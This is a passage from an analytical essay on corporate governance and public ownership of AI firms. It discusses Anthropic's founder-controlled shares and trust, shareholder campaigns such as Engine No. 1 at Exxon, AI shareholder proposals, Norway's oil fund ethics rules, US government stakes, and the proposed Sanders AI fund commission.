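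The special shares also protect a company against a hostile takeover. Anthropic has long warned that powerful AI could fall into the hands of authoritarian governments or criminals, so it has reason to avoid being open to the highest bidder. In the filing, the co-founders describe themselves as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," though they have an interest in that judgment. Older companies have used special shares for more ordinary reasons. The family that controls the New York Times has long elected most of its directors through a special class of stock, partly to protect the newsroom from investors who would prefer to spend less on the newspaper.

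In Ritter's figures for technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with more than one class of stock beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not explain the difference, because founders can demand extra votes only when investors badly want the shares, and the companies investors want most may simply be the better ones. The figures also measure what shareholders earned, so they are no evidence that founder control was good for anybody else.

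### The case against

Founder control lets founders keep to their principles, but it also shields them when they make mistakes. Lucian Bebchuk and the legal scholar Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that a founder's advantage over other managers fades with time, but he keeps his votes. They also worried about founders who sell most of their stock, because those founders then lose little by running the company badly. They wanted extra votes to expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders renewed them, but Anthropic's Class F shares have no expiry date.

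The worry about small stakes applies to Anthropic in an unusual way. If the co-founders keep their pledges to give away 80% of their shares, they will together own about 2% of the company. That makes them less accountable to investors, but it also gives them less to gain from haste, and someone who accepts Roemer's argument should want the second effect. The effect is probably small. A $20 billion stake cut by 80% is still worth $4 billion, and in the earlier model a household with only $5 million in the firm wanted to skip nearly all ten weeks of testing, so if the co-founders are cautious, it will be because of their convictions.

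The trust relies on the trustees' convictions, though it is supposed to provide a check that doesn't rely on the co-founders'. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The co-founders helped choose the first trustees. Daniela Amodei also sits on the board committee that gets advance notice of new appointments. Nasdaq's rules don't require Anthropic to keep that committee independent, because the trust controls the company.

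Outsiders could not read the trust's rules until shortly before the listing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported in late October that Anthropic had not disclosed them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers in health, diplomacy, economics and physics support his view. The trustees may still be good judges of whether a director is honest and careful, which is most of their job.

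The trust might turn out to be strong, but nobody has yet seen it overrule management on anything costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that decisions to release dangerous models must go to the board.

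Abolishing special voting shares would not do much for the public either. If every Meta share had one vote, a 5% public fund would have 5% of the votes and Zuckerberg about 14%. The rest would belong mostly to fund managers and wealthy investors, who would gain far more power than the public. Someone who mainly fears that profit will win out over safety might reasonably prefer a founder she trusts to a one-share-one-vote company with a small public stake. A public fund with half the votes would have much more influence, but at Anthropic even half the stock would not give it half the votes.

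## What shareholders have changed by voting and campaigning

For decades, investors with far less than 5% of a company have tried to change what it does by persuading other shareholders to vote with them, and a few have won.

### The tools

Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, a company must include a shareholder's qualifying proposal in the voting papers it sends to all shareholders. An investor qualifies with $2,000 of shares held for three years, or $25,000 held for one. Most proposals ask for a report or a new policy. The votes are usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority, though directors who do so may lose support at the next board election.

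Director elections bind the company. A challenger can nominate rival candidates, send out its own voting papers and campaign for its candidates, which costs millions of dollars. Campaigning against sitting directors without offering replacements costs less. In 2026, investors campaigned this way against Amazon director Jonathan Rubinstein because Amazon had kept some proposals off its ballot, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026).

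Large investors mostly talk to managers in private. Investors also withdraw many proposals after the company privately promises something in return, so vote counts miss some successes. Shareholders can also sue the directors on the company's behalf, or sell their shares.

### When voting beats selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compared selling shares with voting them. In their model, each investor puts some weight on how her decision affects other people. An investor with a weight of 0 is purely selfish, and one with a weight of 1 values a stranger's dollar as much as her own.

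The oil filter at Kestle Ferries costs the company $2,000 and saves the islanders $20,000 of cleaning. The mainland investor owns 300 of the 1,000 shares, so the filter costs him $600, while everyone else together gains a net $18,600. If his vote decides the matter, he will vote for the filter as long as the weight he puts on other people's interests is above 600/18,600, or about 0.03. If 300 mainlanders owned one share each, the filter would cost each of them $2, and a weight of about 0.0001 would be enough. This is why the model gives the best outcome for society whenever a majority of investors are even slightly responsible and can vote.

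If the investor sells his shares instead, the buyer collects the same dividends and the ferry still leaks. Selling changes the company only if it lowers the share price. A manager who wants the highest price would fit the filter if leaving it off cut the price by more than $2 a share. But a lower price attracts buyers who don't care about the beach, and their buying pushes it back up. Selling therefore works well only when nearly everyone cares a lot. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate that responsible investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point at the companies they avoid. When most investors are purely selfish, selling does more than voting, though Broccardo and colleagues found that neither generally reaches the best outcome.

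The result for voting assumes that the vote takes place, that it binds the company, that the voters understand the harm and that no single investor holds most of the votes. Suppose a safety measure would cost Meta $10 billion and spare other people $20 billion of harm. Mark Zuckerberg, with about 14% of the stock and a majority of the votes, would lose $1.4 billion while everyone else gained $11.4 billion. To vote for the measure, he would have to value a dollar to others at about 12 cents to himself, a thousand times more than the small mainlanders needed to. Plenty of people care that much about others, but the decision would depend on whether Zuckerberg does.

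### How a fund with 0.02% won seats at Exxon

In December 2020, a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 began a campaign against the oil company ExxonMobil. It held only 0.02% of the shares, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). That stake was worth about $50 million when shareholders voted in May 2021.

Exxon lost $22 billion in 2020, and NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021) compares its weak returns over the previous ten years with those of Chevron, Shell, Total and BP. Engine No. 1 nominated four candidates for Exxon's board. It argued that the company had wasted money on expensive projects, had no credible plan for a world that uses less oil, and needed directors who knew the energy business. Investors who didn't care about the climate could vote for its candidates to protect their money.

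Exxon tried to prevent the contest by appointing three new directors of its own choice, including a former head of the Malaysian state oil company (*Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). But the biggest American public pension funds had already promised to support the challengers (*Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats*, Morningstar).

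The large fund managers then decided the result. BlackRock, with 6.7% of the shares, voted for three of the four candidates, and Vanguard voted for two (ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021)). State Street also backed at least two. Together, the three managers held about a fifth of Exxon. Individuals owned roughly 40% and usually side with management, but they could not prevent Gregory Goff, Kaisa Hietala and Alexander Karsner from winning three of the twelve board seats in May 2021.

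### What Exxon did next

Exxon's published plans changed within a year. It promised to spend $15 billion on lower-emission projects between 2022 and 2027, and in January 2022 it set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. It later raised the budget to as much as $30 billion for 2025 to 2030, then cut it to about $20 billion in December 2025. Exxon plans to invest around $30 billion a year in total, so lower-emission projects get roughly a tenth of its investment.

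Exxon's oil and gas production rose from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to about 4.7 million in 2025. Burning an extra million barrels a day releases well over 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly as much as all of Exxon's own operations, and the company's net-zero aim doesn't cover those emissions. Part of the increase came from buying Pioneer, a shale oil company, for about $60 billion in 2024. Pioneer would have pumped much of that oil anyway, so the rise overstates what Exxon added to the world's emissions. Even so, the three new directors did not turn Exxon away from oil.

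Exxon also became more hostile to campaigners. In January 2024, it sued two small investors, Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, over a proposal that asked for faster emissions cuts. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the lawsuit. A judge dismissed the case in June, after Arjuna promised not to file such a proposal again. CalPERS, the Californian pension fund that had backed Engine No. 1, voted against Exxon's whole board that spring, but every director won easily.

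No shareholder proposal reached Exxon's ballot in 2025. That autumn, the company began letting individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares with the board. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that shareholders approved Exxon's move from New Jersey to Texas in 2026. Texas law lets a company accept proposals only from shareholders who own at least $1 million or 3% of its stock.

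Engine No. 1's campaign replaced a quarter of Exxon's board and probably sped up the company's climate promises, though Shell and BP had made similar ones without losing a board contest. I see little sign that it reduced emissions. High oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine made Exxon very profitable, which removed the discontent that had won Engine No. 1 its votes. In January 2025, Engine No. 1 announced a partnership with Chevron to build gas-fired power plants for data centres.

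### Evidence from many companies

In a 2015 study, Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li examined 2,152 private approaches that one large investor made to 613 American companies about environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. Of these approaches, 18% succeeded. In the year after a first approach, the companies' shares beat those of similar companies by 2.3% on average. The gain was 7.1% where the approach succeeded and about zero where it failed. But the investor chose which companies to approach, and may have succeeded mostly at those that were about to change anyway.

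S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan, Kunal Sachdeva and Varun Sharma studied a campaign by New York City's pension funds, which in 2014 asked 75 companies to let shareholders nominate directors on the company's own ballot. The funds picked many of the companies for their climate records. The researchers compared the targeted companies' factories with others before and after the campaign, using the pollution figures that each plant reports to the government. Toxic releases fell by about 13% at the targeted companies' plants, which spent more on pollution control and did not cut production. This is the best evidence I know of that shareholder campaigns can reduce an external harm. But these campaigners were large investors who threatened directors' seats, and the government already measured the harm at every plant, whereas nobody measures the harm from AI models this way.

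Votes are harder to study, because companies whose shareholders support a proposal differ from companies whose shareholders reject it. The economists Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe dealt with this by comparing proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed. According to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026), a shareholder campaigner's case for keeping Rule 14a-8, they found that passing a governance proposal raised the share price by 1.3%, and that each change a company adopted added about 2.8% to its value. Their method needs votes close to 50%, which environmental and social proposals rarely reach.

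### What shareholders have asked of AI companies

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Some of the fall may come from weaker proposals, since the number of proposals reached ten for the first time in 2026.

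Founders' votes lower the reported support for shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that every ten-vote share went against each proposal and subtracting those votes. These estimates are upper limits, because outside support was lower if any holders of ten-vote shares didn't vote or voted in favor. In *Meta AGM Results*, corpgov subtracted Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes. The Microsoft figures for 2025 come from Microsoft (2025).

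| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Vote in favour | Estimate without founders | Known change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | No founder bloc | None |
| Microsoft, 2024 | A report on where it gets AI training data | About 36% | No founder bloc | None |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on oversight of AI data use | 13.4% | No founder bloc | None |
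| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on how well it stops customers from abusing human rights with its technology | 26.3% | No founder bloc | Summary of a review, June 2026 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on data centres in Saudi Arabia and similar countries | 27.5% | No founder bloc | None |
| Amazon, 2025 | A plan to meet climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | Not available | None |
| Amazon, 2026 | The same | 18.4% | Not available | None |
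| Alphabet, 2025 | A report on oversight of AI training data | 12.3% | Not available | None |
| Alphabet, 2026 | The same | 12.2% | 38% | None |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% | None |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight by the board's audit committee | 3.7% | 12% | A new risk committee, created before the vote |
| Meta, 2025 | A report on oversight of AI training data | 9.9% | Not available | None |
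| Meta, 2026 | The same | 10.2% | 33% | None |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on data protection and its chatbots | 6.6% | 21% | None |

All of these proposals failed, and the AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta would have failed even without the founders' votes. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, submitted the training data proposals, which did best at both companies in 2026. It stressed the risk to the companies' finances as well as to the public.

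No proposal in the table asked a company to delay a model, test it for longer or use less computing power, so shareholders had no chance to vote for the caution that most Americans favour in polls. Most shareholders did not even vote for proposals that asked only for a report. This supports the view that the present owners want something different from the public.

The two changes in the table probably had other causes. Alphabet's board pointed to its new risk committee when it opposed the audit committee proposal, but Alphabet had already promised such a committee in 2025 to settle a shareholder lawsuit. In that suit, pension funds that owned Alphabet shares accused its directors of allowing antitrust violations. Alphabet also agreed in the settlement to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years.

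Microsoft stopped supplying some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, after journalists reported that the unit was storing surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's first review had found no such misuse. Shareholders voted on the human rights proposal ten weeks after Microsoft stopped the services. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), Microsoft's summary of the second review leaves out its methods and specific findings. Supporters, led by an order of nuns, have filed the proposal again for the meeting on 8 December 2026. Together they hold more than $300 million in shares, almost four times as much as last year's group.

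### The rules are changing

SEC staff used to tell companies whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot, but in November 2025 they stopped answering most of these requests. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and the staff agreed on five. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, Glass Lewis found. Across the market, 47% fewer environmental and social proposals went to a vote than a year earlier (EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026)). Average support for all shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% (Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026)), perhaps because the least popular ones were no longer on the ballot.

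In September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, its rule on shareholder proposals. Under *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026), state law and each company's own documents would decide whether shareholders can make proposals. Shareholders could still raise proposals at the meeting, but managers could vote against them on behalf of everyone who had returned a voting form without ticking a box to prevent this. The SEC argues that Congress never gave it the power to make the rule and expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year. McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. Comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC could vote before the 2027 meetings. Microsoft has agreed to keep shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights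 through 2027*).

Abolishing the rule would not stop campaigns like Engine No. 1's, because a challenger in a director contest sends out its own voting papers. Engine No. 1 spent about $12.5 million. Unlike the nuns, a public fund with billions of dollars could afford to spend that much every year.

### Could it happen at a frontier AI firm?

Engine No. 1 won its contest for Exxon board seats because Exxon's shares carried one vote each. Among the developers of large AI models, Microsoft and Amazon have the same arrangement, so an investor could fight a similar contest there. At Alphabet in 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote got only 31% of the vote, although an estimated 96% of votes supported it when shares that carry ten votes each are excluded. At Meta, about 85% of outside shareholders' votes supported the same change, and it also failed. The founders' extra votes would defeat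 a contest for board seats at either company, and the founders of SpaceX and Anthropic have similar protection.

The fund managers whose support won the Exxon vote have since become more cautious. BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4% three years later. In February 2025, the SEC's staff warned large investors that they could lose access to a simpler way of reporting their holdings if they pressed companies too hard, and BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies. The coal lawsuit described earlier gives them another reason for caution.

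Campaigners would also find it harder to make a financial case. Alphabet earned $132 billion in 2025, 32% more than the year before, so its shareholders are much less angry than Exxon's were. Campaigners can argue that careless use of training data will lead to costly lawsuits. It would be much harder to argue that a company should give up $10 billion to test a model for another week, unless investors believed a disaster was likely enough to threaten their other holdings.

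A small public stake would not change these conditions much. If Alphabet had issued enough one-vote shares to give a public fund 5% of the company, and the fund had backed the 2026 proposal on training data, support would have risen from 12% to about 16%. At Microsoft, a fund with a 5% stake would have raised support for the human rights proposal from 26% to about 32%. The fund would still have had to win over more than a quarter of the opposing votes to pass it.

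## Who would vote the public's shares

Citizens who owned AI firms through a public fund would almost never vote the shares themselves. They would elect a government, the government would set up the fund, and the fund's managers would vote. Such arrangements create what economists call an agency problem, because a person acting for someone else has interests of their own and usually knows more about the job. A public fund has this problem twice, between citizens and their government and between the government and the fund.

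Suppose the 400 island households put their Kestle Ferries shares into a fund that the island council runs. Most of them want the winter boat, which would cut the fund's yearly dividend from $16,000 to $4,000. But the council leases the harbour to Kestle and uses the rent to pay for the school, so the councillors would rather not quarrel with Ruth. They hire an accountant to vote the shares and judge her work once a year by the dividend, so she votes for directors who oppose the winter boat. Nobody has cheated, and a household that dislikes the result can only vote against its councillor at the next election, when the main issue may be the road.

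### Norway's fund

Norway has the largest working example of a public stake in AI firms. Its Government Pension Fund Global, or Oil Fund, invests the state's oil and gas money abroad. The fund is worth about $2.3 trillion and owns parts of more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). In mid-2025 it held 1.35% of Microsoft, a stake worth $50 billion and second in value only to its stake in Nvidia, Fouche and Adomaitis of Reuters reported.

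The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) describes how parliament endorses the main choices, including the ethical rules, and leaves individual investments to people closer to the markets. The finance ministry is responsible for the fund, and Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it through an arm called Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). The bank's governor answers to parliament at a public hearing. The Norwegian government attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money the state paid in and the return on the index that the ministry chose. NBIM therefore has the narrow job of owning a small part of nearly everything and trying to do slightly better than the index.

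NBIM has told companies what it expects of them on AI. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Smith Ihenacho, write that boards are accountable for how their companies develop and use the technology. Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, independent auditors should check those systems regularly, and systems that could do severe harm should have extra controls. They also favour comprehensive regulation, because they think a long-term investor in the whole market gains from it. A cautious citizen might ask for much the same but might also want firms to slow down, whereas NBIM asks boards only to balance the risks against competitive deployment.

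The fund's votes at technology companies have been mixed.

| Meeting | Proposal | The fund's vote | Votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on operating in countries with serious human rights problems | For | 27.5% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on how well it stops customers from abusing human rights with its technology | Against | 26.3% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Assessment of data protection and its chatbots | For | Failed |
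| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on the risks of government use of its cloud and AI | For | Failed |
| Palantir, June 2026 | Human rights impact assessment | For | 56% of votes from outside investors |

At Meta, Norway's wealth fund backed five of the ten shareholder proposals, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment*. It also withheld its vote from Elkann, a director, because it thought he had too little time for the job. Shareholders rejected all ten proposals and re-elected every director (Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026)). At Alphabet, the fund sided with a coalition of more than 40 investors against the management and lost again (Fortune (2026)). The fund's 1.22% of Palantir's shares gave it 0.89% of the votes, according to figures in ThePrint, an Indian news site.

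Norwegian opinion seems to affect these votes. The same news story describes a fund that is becoming more political because the public watches it closely. BlackRock, which has no comparable public watching it, had almost stopped backing environmental and social proposals by 2024. But the Norwegian fund backed only 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to IPE (2026), a magazine for pension investors.

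NBIM's own voting rules would also stop it from voting for the kind of caution that most people favour in polls. One of the standard reasons it publishes for voting no is that a proposal appears to impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods. A proposal to delay a model or limit the computing power a firm uses for research would do that. NBIM also opposed a report on the improper use of outside data to develop AI, because it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed the risk.

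### When the ethics rules reached the technology companies

Norway's fund can also act on its owners' values by refusing to own a company. A Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends exclusions, and Norges Bank decides. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because of how the Israeli authorities used the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the sale, according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*.

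The council planned to look next at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. On 4 November 2025 the government rushed a proposal through parliament that put the council's work on hold. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said the rules could have forced the fund out of some of the world's largest companies, undermining its purpose as a broadly diversified investor (The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025)). The seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shares. Stoltenberg estimated that up to $230 billion of technology holdings were at risk, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025).

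In his argument about public bads, Roemer assumed that equal owners would be small owners, but Norwegians are not. Divided among 5.6 million people, $230 billion comes to about $41,000 each, compared with the roughly $20,600 in AI shares that the Sanders bill would give each American. The fund also pays for about a quarter of Norway's national budget, and the people the technology might have harmed in this case lived in Gaza. Owners in that position have strong reasons to keep their shares.

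The vote was 85 to 17 in a parliament of 169 members (Bloomberg, *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments*, 2025). The governing Labour party won with support from the centre-right opposition and against its usual allies on the left. Arild Hermstad, who leads the Greens, said it meant that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want". NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* criticises the pause on the same ground.

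Elected politicians made this decision, not the fund's managers. It is hard to say whether the decision went against the public's wishes, but if it did, the failure was between citizens and their government. Norwegians who wanted the shares sold could vote for parties that agreed, but those parties were in the minority. However, the government acted within three months of the Caterpillar sale, after Washington had complained, and left the country almost no time to discuss the change. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warns that foreigners may see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly.

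A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed new rules on 15 October 2026. When the Council on Ethics finds a risk of serious wrongdoing, Norges Bank would normally first try to change the company as a shareholder and would exclude it only if that failed. The council would no longer recommend which step to take. Norges Bank would still publish the names of excluded companies and the reasons, according to NHH.

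The change has some merit, since selling shares rarely changes a company. But where founders hold most of the votes, as they do at Meta and Alphabet, the fund can do little as a shareholder either. Roger Schjerva of the consultancy Rud Pedersen writes in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?", 2026) that the proposals would also favour the technology companies by requiring Norges Bank to consider whether the fund could stay broadly diversified without a company, and how strongly the company's home country might retaliate. A large American firm would then be safer from exclusion than a small firm from a weak country, whatever either had done. A threat of tariffs might be enough to prevent exclusion if Norges Bank believed it.

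Most of the political argument since then has been about nuclear weapons, because the committee would also let the fund buy shares in some of the companies that make them for Norway's allies. The Socialist Left and the Greens attacked the report, the Conservatives called it a good starting point and the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The government will make its own proposal after a consultation. Norwegians can follow this debate in public, which citizens of most countries cannot do for the shares their governments own.

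### The US government as a shareholder

The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than two dozen companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), who favour public ownership, complain in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the public debate Norway had was mostly missing. In the largest of the early deals, in August 2025, the government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, for about 10% of the company. By July 2026 the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid.

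The Intel deal makes the government a passive owner, with no board seat or special right to information, and requires it to vote with the board on nearly everything. This makes Intel's directors harder to challenge. With 10% of the votes already on the board's side, a shareholder proposal that the board opposes needs about 56% of the remaining votes to pass. The government can also buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories.

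The president influenced Intel before the government owned any of its shares. On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Tan met him four days later, and the government announced the deal to take a stake on 22 August. Trump has praised Tan since. Trump's leverage came from grants that Intel was waiting for and from the powers of his office, which include tariffs and export controls.

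U.S. Steel is almost the reverse case. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in June 2025, the American government received a single "golden share". The share pays nothing, but U.S. Steel needs the holder's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send jobs or production abroad, cut its promised investments or close certain plants. The company's charter gives these rights to Donald Trump by name, or to a person he chooses, for as long as he is president. After that they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

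The administration used the share within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told about 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel slabs. The Wall Street Journal reported that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told the company the president would not allow it. U.S. Steel reversed its decision within days.

This one golden share has given the government more say over U.S. Steel than 10% of the stock gives it over Intel. The workers of Granite City and the president each got something they wanted, so this case doesn't show how a president would use the share when the two disagree. A president who holds a golden share in an AI firm might use it, without asking Congress, to delay a dangerous model or to stop the firm from refusing work for the police or the army.

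### Pension funds between two parties

CalPERS, which pays the pensions of California's public employees, has more than $500 billion. Its members elect six of the thirteen people on its board, and the rest are state officials or people appointed by politicians. Its shares in technology companies already give California's public employees an indirect stake in AI, and some large public pension funds also stood to gain from Anthropic's listing, according to Hornstein in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

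CalPERS has faced pressure from both sides. In 2015 California's legislature told it to sell its shares in coal companies, and some legislators later tried to make it sell oil and gas as well, which it opposed. Its board had decided in 2000 to give up tobacco shares, and it extended that ban in 2016 despite a consultant's estimate that the ban had cost the fund about $3 billion. In 2018 the fund's members voted out the board's president, Priya Mathur, and elected Jason Perez to her seat, a police sergeant who wanted the fund to concentrate on returns. In 2024 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused CalPERS of belonging to a "climate cartel".

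Republican states have put opposite demands on their own funds. A Texas school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock in 2024 because state officials thought the firm was boycotting oil companies. Florida passed a law in 2023 requiring its public funds to consider only financial factors when they invest and vote. Under either party, the winners of the last election set the rules for voting a teacher's shares in these states.

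A 2018 paper by Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh found that American public pension funds with more state officials on their boards earned less from private equity funds, which buy whole companies, usually ones that do not trade on an exchange. These pension funds earned less even though the officials tended to know more about finance than other trustees. The gap was larger where the finance industry had given the officials more campaign money. Boards dominated by elected members also did worse, but by less, apparently because those members had less financial experience.

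That evidence matters less for a fund that receives its shares through a tax, because it would hardly pick investments. A 2012 study by Ashwini Agrawal is more relevant because it examined how pension funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, voted in elections of company directors. After several unions left the federation in 2005, the funds opposed directors less often at the companies whose workers those unions represented. The companies had not changed, so the funds had probably been voting in the interests of the federation's members at those companies, and not only in the interests of the pensioners whose money they managed.

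The funds' votes followed the interests of the organisation behind the trustees, and changed when those interests changed. That could matter even to someone who wants the public's shares to protect workers and sees nothing wrong with how the funds voted, because a federal AI fund's votes could follow an administration's interests in the same way.

### Seven commissioners

The Sanders bill contains several protections against this. The commissioners who would vote the public's shares would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own any part of a covered company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving the commission. The commission would have to publish how it had voted four times a year. The two-year rule would exclude many of the people who understand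 frontier models best.

The appointment rules are the weaker part. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House write the lists of candidates, and the minority party's leaders write none, although commissioners will come from a list of "bipartisan names" according to the sponsors' summary of the bill. For five of the seven seats, the two leaders must consult the senior minority member of a committee, but they can ignore the advice. When Sanders introduced the bill in June 2026, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, so they would have written every list and chosen every commissioner. At most four commissioners can come from one party, but the other three could have been independents who agreed with the four.

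The U.S. Senate bill also does not stagger the commissioners' terms, so they would all start together. If the first commissioners took office in late 2027, their terms would end in late 2032 and their successors' terms in late 2037. One president might replace the whole commission in a few months, while another, in office from 2033 to January 2037, might appoint nobody unless a commissioner left early. The Federal Reserve's governors, by comparison, serve overlapping fourteen-year terms.

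The commissioners also cannot rely on the limits on removal. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of independent agencies while they were suing to keep their jobs, although the law protected them in nearly the same words as it would protect the commissioners. The commission would sit inside the Treasury, which would make it even harder to argue that it was independent of the president. A commissioner who expected to lose her job for voting against the president's wishes might follow them without being asked.

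The bill's five goals would do little to hold a commissioner to account, because the bill does not rank them. Suppose an AI firm wants to release a model that could replace many translators. The release would hurt worker welfare but help the firm's solvency. Delaying it for more testing would help public safety but might hurt competition by leaving the market to one rival. A commissioner could defend a vote for or against the release by naming one of the five goals. The economist Michael Jensen made this objection to companies that promise to serve everybody. He thought that a manager with several goals and no way to trade them off had no goal at all.

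Some public bodies manage well enough with more than one goal. The Federal Reserve has to pursue both high employment and stable prices, and Congress did not rank them. But the public can see the unemployment and inflation rates every month, and the Federal Reserve has set a 2% inflation target. No such figure measures the harm that an AI firm avoids. Congress could narrow the problem by ranking public safety first, or by making the commission write down its voting policy in advance and explain every departure from it.

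One clause would take away much of a common owner's power to influence the race between AI firms. It would bar the commission from using its votes at competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. The rule is sensible for preventing price increases, but it would probably also prohibit votes to slow down research at OpenAI and Anthropic in the same month, since the speed of research is a large part of how these firms compete. The commission might then have to ask each firm to slow down alone, which none of them wants to do.

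### Letting citizens vote, or letting nobody vote

A fund could pass its votes to the citizens who own it. The closest examples are Vanguard's and BlackRock's voting choice programs and the ballots at the Dutch shop workers' fund, where few of those eligible took part. Citizens would also have a lot to vote on. Alphabet's shareholders voted on 24 items in 2026, and the Sanders bill would cover many companies. Most citizens would ignore the ballots, so the fund would need a rule for their shares. If it copied the votes of those who did take part, a few million people would decide how the whole fund voted.

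Companies would also campaign for the public's votes. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure in California that exempted them from a law on employing their drivers, and won with nearly 59% of the vote. An AI firm that expected to earn $10 billion by skipping a week of safety testing could match that spending with only 2% of the gain.

Citizens chosen at random have more time to think and are harder to reach with advertising. In Norway, seven charities and civic groups organised an assembly of 56 randomly chosen people from across the country, which met between January and May 2025 to advise on how Norway should use its oil wealth (Citizens Assembly for Norway's Future). The panel wanted the country's oil fund to set aside a fixed percentage for sustainable investments in developing countries and to accept higher risk and lower returns on that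 part, Reuters reported. An equal share of the fund came to $326,000 per person, and the members were willing to give up some of their return to help foreigners, which few models of self-interested owners would predict. But only the organisers had promised to accept the advice, and parliament did not have to follow it.

A panel also treats minorities better than a ballot does. In the earlier example, a self-interested majority would approve a decision that cost a tenth of the people $4,000 each. If a panel of 56 were drawn at random from the same population, the chance that it included nobody from the harmed tenth would be about 1 in 365. A typical panel would include five or six people who stood to lose. The majority could still outvote them, but would hear from them over several weekends before deciding.

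The people who run a panel can still steer it by choosing the experts and writing the questions, and 56 people cannot vote on hundreds of items a year. A panel could instead write the fund's voting policy every two years, and professional managers could apply it. The Dutch fund came closest to this when it held a vote of its whole membership after its panel of 49.

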